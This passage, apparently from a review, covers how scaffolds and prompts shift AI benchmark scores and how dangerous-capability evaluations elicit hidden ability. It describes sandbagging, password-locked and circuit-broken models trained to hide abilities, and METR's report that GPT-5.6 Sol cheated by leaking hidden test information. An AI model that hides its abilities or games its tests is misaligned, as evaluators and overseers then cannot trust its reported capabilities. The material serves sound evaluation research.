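Starace also predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. With the affected runs excluded, this held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus already solved 83% of the easier questions with plain ReAct, so a better scaffold had little room to raise its score. The small gaps for newer models on SWE-bench Verified may have the same cause. If so, scaffolds could matter again on harder coding tasks.

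### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules by playing, and it scores higher if it needs fewer moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores for OpenAI's new model: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. (ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, calls a scaffold a harness.)

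The main difference is what information the model retains between requests. With the Standard harness, Astra retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations through a feature called compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI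 has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this result.

The two top scores for Astra also come from different effort settings. ARC Prize's full results make a fairer comparison possible:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
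| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, changing the scaffold changed the score by at least 36 points. More effort generally raised scores with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, so testing only one would have misled an evaluator about the effect of effort in the other. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

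A stronger model wrote StoryCoder's narratives, but the Provider Adapter only lets Astra keep using its own earlier work, so the 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can play these games. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing developers' models, because it gives every model the same simple interface. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of TNW's own, mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses. They compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

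### Do models keep their rank when the scaffold changes?

If a better scaffold raised every model's score by the same amount, evaluators could still trust the ranking. Rewording a prompt can change which model comes out ahead, so it matters whether changing the scaffold can too. Starace cites *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) for the finding that rankings stay stable when scaffolds change, but Ndzomga instead tested whether a short version of a benchmark can replace the full one.

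Ndzomga ranked agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, on eight benchmarks, and proposed shortening a benchmark to the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. To test how well shortened benchmarks work for new scaffolds, Ndzomga left out all agents with one scaffold, selected tasks using the remaining agents, and checked whether those tasks ranked the omitted agents correctly. The best selection method for each benchmark put about 90% of agent pairs in the right order. Exact scores were harder to predict than rankings.

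Each agent keeps the same scaffold in the short test and the full one, so this can't show whether models keep their rank when the scaffold changes. Suppose two models have these scores:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 60% | 50% |
| Model Y | 55% | 65% |

If model X scores higher than model Y with scaffold A but lower with scaffold B, a short test could still rank all four model-scaffold pairs in the same order as the full benchmark. Some agreement between the two is built in, because the short test's tasks are also part of the full benchmark.

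Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the stability of model rankings directly, using 22 benchmarks. They calculate how well the ranking of models under one scaffold matches the ranking under another. With a large number of tasks, their measure simplifies to

R = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction)

V_model is the variance in the models' average performance across scaffolds. V_interaction is the variance in how much particular models gain from particular scaffolds. An improvement that is the same for every model doesn't appear in the formula, because it can't change their order. R is 1 if every scaffold gives the same ranking, and close to 0 if the ranking under one scaffold barely predicts the ranking under another.

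The estimated reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, by contrast, had a reliability of at least 0.93 on every benchmark. This agrees with Ndzomga's finding that agent leaderboards can rank agents reliably without ranking the underlying models reliably.

If the two variances are equal, adding tasks can't raise the reliability of a ranking from one scaffold above 0.5. Averaging each model's results over four scaffolds divides V_interaction by four and raises the limit to 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with the scaffolds in their data, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by no more than about 0.10.

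The evidence on coding agents is still limited. Hardy and colleagues' data for the small version of SWE-bench Verified include 24 models and two scaffolds but only 26 combinations of the two, so at most two models ran with both scaffolds. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one model ran with both.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* treats each of 20 leaderboard scores as the sum of a scaffold effect and a model effect. This formula fits the scores very closely, and if it were exactly right, every scaffold would rank the models in the same order. But with ten scaffolds and seven models, the formula has 16 adjustable numbers for 20 scores, so the close fit is only weak evidence for it.

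*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks, changing only the scaffold. Scores moved by up to 26.7 points, but that is only four tasks, and no difference within a single model was statistically significant. All three models scored lowest with ReAct. A scaffold with exemplars tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, so exemplars in an agent's software can still affect a comparison between models.

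One way to make coding scores more comparable is to give every model the same scaffold. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes an official "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs every model with a minimal agent. Its ranking could still favour models that suit that agent. The four models in the SWE-bench Verified table above rank in the same order with mini-SWE-agent as with their developers' scaffolds, but Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is 2.6 points with mini-SWE-agent and 4.7 with the developers' scaffolds. Models with closer scores could easily change places when the scaffold changes.

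## How capability evaluations came to treat a score from one prompt

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it scores low on a benchmark of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a protected network. But a poor prompt or scaffold can also lower the score. Since 2024, evaluators and regulators have written rules about how hard testers must try to get a model to succeed before they conclude that it can't do the task.

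### Why the best score found is only a lower bound

A model can do a task if at least one prompt gets it to do so, and one valid success is enough to establish this under the test's conditions. A failure with one prompt shows very little, because saying that the model can't do the task means that no prompt someone might write would work.

The same applies to success rates. Let s(q) be the share of problems that a model would solve on average with prompt q. If T is the set of prompts that the evaluators tried and U is the larger set that users could write, then

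max s(q) over T ≤ max s(q) over U

Trying more prompts can raise the best score found, but that score can't exceed what the model would get with the best possible prompt. It is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

Statistics can limit the uncertainty about a single prompt. If 50 independent attempts at a problem all fail, the success rate with that prompt is probably below about 6%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. No such calculation works for untried prompts, because evaluators don't try a random sample of all possible prompts. The prompt that matters may be one an attacker finds after weeks of work.

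The argument applies only to valid successes. It does not apply when the model reproduced a memorised solution, used an answer given away in the prompt, or passed the scorer with a trick.

Evaluators can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a different prompt might always have worked. They have to make a narrower claim, such as that a person with certain skills and a certain budget would be unlikely to get the model to succeed. The rules of the last few years are largely attempts to specify those skills and that budget.

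### METR's guidelines

In March 2024, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for elicitation. They aim for a score that reflects what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work. METR gives three reasons for not simply testing the model as it is:

- Someone who steals the model, or downloads it if it is public, can fine-tune it.
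- Users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools.
- A developer could adjust a model so that it fails the tasks in the test but keeps most of its ability. This is harder to get away with if evaluators actively try to raise the score.

The evaluators start by giving the model basic fine-tuning, suitable tools and the best available scaffold. METR advises using "the highest-performing version" if there are several versions of the model or scaffold. The evaluators then study the model's failures on a development set of tasks, fix what they can, and run the model on a separate test set.

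How evaluators treat a failure depends on its cause. A spurious failure, such as the software cutting off part of the instructions or the model ignoring a simple format, has a simple fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. Evaluators should correct these failures even on the test set, and may count the run as a success. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce real failures on the development set, but any that remain on the test set count against the model.

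METR calls the remaining cases tradeoffs, because fixing a failure on one kind of task may cause failures on another. A model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators can either correct these failures as if they were spurious or address them on the development set and accept any that remain.

Several results from the prompt studies fit these categories. If o3-mini scored 59.8% with the bare prompt because the software failed to extract its programs, the low score was spurious. The library request doesn't say whether to list branches with no late books, so a reasonable answer can fail, which METR would call a task bug. Explained exemplars may be a tradeoff, since they scored highest on New Tasks but below plain step-by-step exemplars on Existing Tasks.

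METR's guidelines favor higher scores. Evaluators may exclude or repeat runs because of spurious failures, but if doing so significantly lowers the total score, METR treats it as a sign of gaming. At the end, the evaluators declare that they don't know of "any easy ways the model performance could be dramatically improved". Ideally, another team then tries to get a higher score.

Evaluators don't have to declare that no such improvement exists. METR points out that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might bring large gains within a week. The declaration therefore depends heavily on how much they know and how hard they looked. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

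### The UK protocol and the EU Code of Practice

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the British government body uses in its own tests. The steps include setting a baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot study, keeping test data from leaking into development work, fixing egregious failures and "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance".

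Nobody can try every prompt, but the AI Security Institute also has its researchers report failed attempts. This keeps colleagues from repeating them and shows how many attempts it took to get the best score.

The AI Security Institute also uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and available computing power. A test might show that a novice with a chat window fails, but not what an expert with a multi-agent scaffold could do. According to research the institute cites, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

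In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which turned similar advice into commitments. Its safety chapter covers models that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign the chapter must test these models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". They must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

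The Code lists ways to do this, including more computation at test time, better scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, companies must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk and "match the expected use context" of the model, for instance by testing it with an equivalent scaffold. A single prompt is unlikely to satisfy both requirements, because the first concerns what an attacker could achieve and the second concerns what will happen in normal use.

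Under the Code, testers also need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough time, and engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks. It also suggests varying the strength of the prompts as one way to show that a result is sound.

A low score can also exempt a model from some testing. Under the Code, a company may treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher than the older one on certain lightweight benchmarks. The company then doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators. If a poor prompt caused the low score, the company could skip the tests most likely to expose the mistake. The Code therefore requires a safety margin for measurement error, but it doesn't specify how large.

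The elicitation requirement is similarly hard to check. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but it sets no minimum number of prompts or hours, so a company that tried five prompts and one that tried 500 could both claim to comply.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can choose other ways to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to follow a year later.

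### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the Code's requirements with the elicitation reported by eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The practices it records include extra computation at test time, such as flexible token limits in tests of hacking ability and pass@5 scores in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

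The number of attempts an evaluation should allow depends on the attacker. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for developers, advises allowing many attempts where this is relevant to the threat, as it often is for code. Pass@k suits an attacker who can test each program, while the accuracy of a single choice is more relevant if the attacker can't.

Giving outside evaluators better access also reduces the risk of under-elicitation. Before testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, another version described as "railfree", the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding scaffold. This resembles the access the EU Code asks for. It removes some of the ordinary reasons evaluators miss the best prompt, though it doesn't ensure that they will find it.

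### Models trained to hide an ability

Nobody knows the highest score an ordinary model could reach, so nobody can check whether an elicitation method has brought out its full ability. Researchers have therefore created models whose hidden ability they know. A password-locked model performs a task well only if the prompt contains a certain password. The researchers measure its score with the password, then test whether another elicitation method can reach the same score without it.

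*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality solutions was often enough to recover the ability, even if they came from a narrow area. Reinforcement learning was less reliable, but it often worked without such solutions if someone could judge the model's answers.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the test harder by including both ordinary password-locked models and models trained with a new method, based on circuit-breaking, that makes the hidden ability more resistant to elicitation. It compared changing the prompt, fine-tuning, and activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs.

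On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning whenever possible.

Evaluators who tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the circuit-broken models couldn't do the code task. The results may differ between the tasks because of the length of the answers. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so a prompt only has to influence one decision. A program contains many decisions, and a model that falls back into its trained weakness at any of them may write a program that fails. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

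The results don't transfer directly to ordinary models. Developers don't normally train a model to fail unless the prompt contains a password, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that elicitation failures may look different when they arise naturally. An ordinary model that does badly because the prompt is unclear may need only a clearer prompt. In that respect, capabilities are probably harder to elicit from the locked models than from most ordinary ones.

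Locked models may be easier to test in another respect, because researchers know the ability is there and so know to keep looking. With an ordinary model, they may stop too early after a series of failed prompts. And if a future model deliberately hid an ability from its testers, it might resist prompting in ways that neither experiment covers. The experiments are therefore a useful check on elicitation methods, but they can't show how much higher an ordinary model would score with a better method.

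If a model succeeds after fine-tuning on thousands of solutions, it may have learned the skill from them. Recovery after only a few examples is better evidence that the ability was already there, which is close to how Chen and colleagues defined capability for Codex in 2021. The distinction may not matter much for a safety decision, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model gets the ability either way.

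### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's cheating can make even a success hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

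The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures. This avoids rewarding the model for work it didn't do, but like any low score, the result may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced more honest attempts and a longer time horizon.

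Counting the attempts as successes makes the opposite mistake. Finding the hidden answer to a programming task shows that a model can exploit a weakness in the test, which may well matter for cybersecurity, but it doesn't show that the model can write the program. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

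It would be better to repair the tasks and run them again. METR's 2024 guidelines allow this if the task or scaffold has a clear bug. They are stricter about calling successes invalid than failures, because a developer could game the evaluation by throwing out many successes.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules. METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to review and approve the post, although METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions because of the review.

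Earlier time horizons also depend on how much effort went into elicitation. As Starace notes, METR's main paper on the method treats its numbers as reasonable lower bounds. The researchers spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. This unequal effort could therefore explain some of the difference between models in the series.

### What published papers test and report

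To judge whether poor elicitation might explain a low score, readers need to know how the researchers tested the model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often published papers report this. They used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They could retrieve the full text of 4,766 of these papers.

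Their main result is a gap of about 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each paper, they calculated

gap = ECI of the strongest model available at the time of the test − ECI of the strongest model in the paper

A paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (ECI 142.0) when GPT-5 (ECI 150) was the strongest available model would have a gap of 8.0 points. *Frontier Lag* reports a median gap of 10.85 points in its abstract and 10.45 in its results section, based on 12,668 papers.

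Gringras and Salahshoor call this distance the "publication elicitation gap", but it measures how far the tested model lagged behind the best one, not how much a better prompt would have raised its score, which is what "elicitation gap" has meant so far. A paper could have a gap of zero even with a terrible prompt, or a gap of 15 with an excellent prompt if it tested an old model.

The size of the gap also depends on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap rose to 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and an ECI score for the tested model, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may not be typical, since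 medical papers gave a date much more often than coding papers. The evidence that published tests lag behind the best models is strong, but the figure of about 10 points is much less certain.

The findings on reporting are more directly relevant to prompts. Of the full texts, 71.9% described the prompting strategy. When the model had a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on, and when the model could use tools, only 5.6% stated whether it had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every item that applied to their model. Coding papers did slightly better, at 2.4%.

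Naming the prompting strategy, such as "zero-shot", doesn't give enough detail to repeat a test. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in which only 49.1% supplied the exact prompt. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. If such a paper reports a failure, readers may take it as a limit of the technology when the cause could be an old model, a missing tool or a badly written prompt.

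To show how such handicaps might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and reduce it in nine steps to 9.9%. The reduction is an illustration, not a measured elicitation gap. Only three of the nine steps use measured results from the same benchmark, and all three also switch to an older model. The other six are estimates.

### Four ways to report a score

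If a score depends on the prompt, an evaluator has to decide which prompt the headline number should represent. The notebook experiment shows how much the choice can matter even when the differences between prompts are fairly small. Four possible rules would give these results for PaChiNCo on New Tasks:

| Rule | pass@30 |
| --- | --- |
| One fixed prompt: the baseline | 47.7% |
| The best prompt found: exemplars with explanations | 52.5% |
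| A distribution over all six prompts | 50.5% on average, from 47.7% to 52.5% |
| An ordinary user's prompt: the baseline without added format details | 43.8% |

One fixed prompt is best for comparing models, because everyone can run the same test and nobody gains an advantage by spending longer on the wording. For example, code-davinci-002 scored 7 points higher than PaChiNCo when both were given the baseline prompt.

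The main objection to using a fixed prompt is that it can suit one model better than another. For instance, a fixed prompt ending in whitespace would have made CodeGen look far worse on ODEX than it was. PaChiNCo may have had an advantage on the baseline, since Google had trained it on millions of notebooks. Results from a fixed prompt are also only weak evidence that a model is safe, because users can write other prompts.

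**The best prompt found** comes closest to what a determined user could achieve, so it suits a safety test best of the four. Its main drawback is that the score depends on how hard the evaluators searched. A company can stop after three prompts if it wants a low score, or try 300 if it wants a high one for advertising. Readers can interpret the score only if the evaluators also report how many prompts they tried and how much time they spent.

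PaChiNCo's best score of 52.5% is a weak lower bound on the model's capability, because Yin and colleagues put little effort into refining their prompts. An engineer who spent a few weeks on the prompts might have gotten a considerably higher score.

Scoring a model on a distribution of prompts shows how sensitive it is to wording and prevents one unusual prompt from determining the result. But there is no agreed population of prompts to draw from, so the average depends partly on how similar prompts are counted. For example, three of the six notebook prompts contain step-by-step exemplars. Counting the average of those three as a single prompt lowers the overall average slightly, from 50.5% to 49.8%.

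An average can also understate a risk. If nine prompts never get a model to complete a harmful task and a tenth succeeds 60% of the time, the average is 6%, but an attacker who knows the tenth prompt will succeed 60% of the time. Reports that give a distribution of scores for a safety test should therefore include the highest score as well as the average.

**An ordinary user's prompt** gives the best idea of how useful a model will be in practice. Most people write a short request without four exemplars, and they leave out details. The table's figure of 43.8% is therefore the baseline score minus the 3.9 points that PaChiNCo lost without the added format details. Even that is optimistic for someone who wants a single program, since PaChiNCo's pass@1 with the baseline prompt was 18.0%.

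It is hard to decide who counts as an ordinary user. A data scientist and a student would write different requests, and both may learn to write better ones. Many users never see the full prompt, because an application adds instructions and context to their request. Evaluators would need a sample of real requests from the product in question, and the result would be out of date once the product changed. They would also learn little about misuse from it, because attackers are unlikely to behave like ordinary users.

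The EU Code's two minimum requirements correspond roughly to testing with the best prompt found and testing with an ordinary user's prompt. A company that reports only one of these results leaves out either what attackers could do or what most customers will experience. It would still need a fixed prompt to compare models over several years.

### Why the best prompt must be chosen on separate problems

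The highest of several scores is usually too high, because picking the best result favors scores that were raised by luck. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. Whatever the prompt, a model always solves 40 of them, never solves another 40, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time. Every prompt then has a true score of 50%. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts, the best will score about 54% on average. On 100 new problems of the same kind, that prompt will score about 50%.

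A valid success on one problem shows that the model can solve that problem, however many prompts the evaluators tried first. But the claim that the model solves 54% of such problems with a certain prompt also applies to new problems. The best score found is a reliable lower bound on accuracy for new problems only if the evaluators measure it on problems they didn't use to choose the prompt, and even then only within the usual margin of error.

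An evaluator who keeps rewriting a prompt after reading the failures may also add hints that help only with those problems. The detailed prompts that Zi and colleagues edited carry this risk. METR's procedure guards against it by using development tasks for all elicitation and test tasks for the final score. If the development score is much higher than the test score, METR recommends checking whether the elicitation was fitted too closely to the development tasks.

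The notebook results allow a rough version of this procedure. Plain step-by-step exemplars had the highest score on Existing Tasks. A researcher who chose a prompt on those tasks would have reported 51.9% on New Tasks, not the 52.5% of the prompt that happened to do best there. The difference of 0.6 points is small because all the step-by-step styles scored about the same. Existing Tasks are easier than New Tasks, so they aren't ideal for choosing a prompt for harder problems.

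A better design would split the New Tasks themselves by notebook, so that problems about the same table stay in the same half. If 35 of the 70 notebooks were used to choose the prompt and the other 35 to compute the final score, the standard error would rise from about 1.9 to 2.7 points, because only half the problems would count towards the score. Evaluators can recover much of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the two scores. If different prompts score best on the two halves, the average describes the method of choosing a prompt rather than any one prompt.
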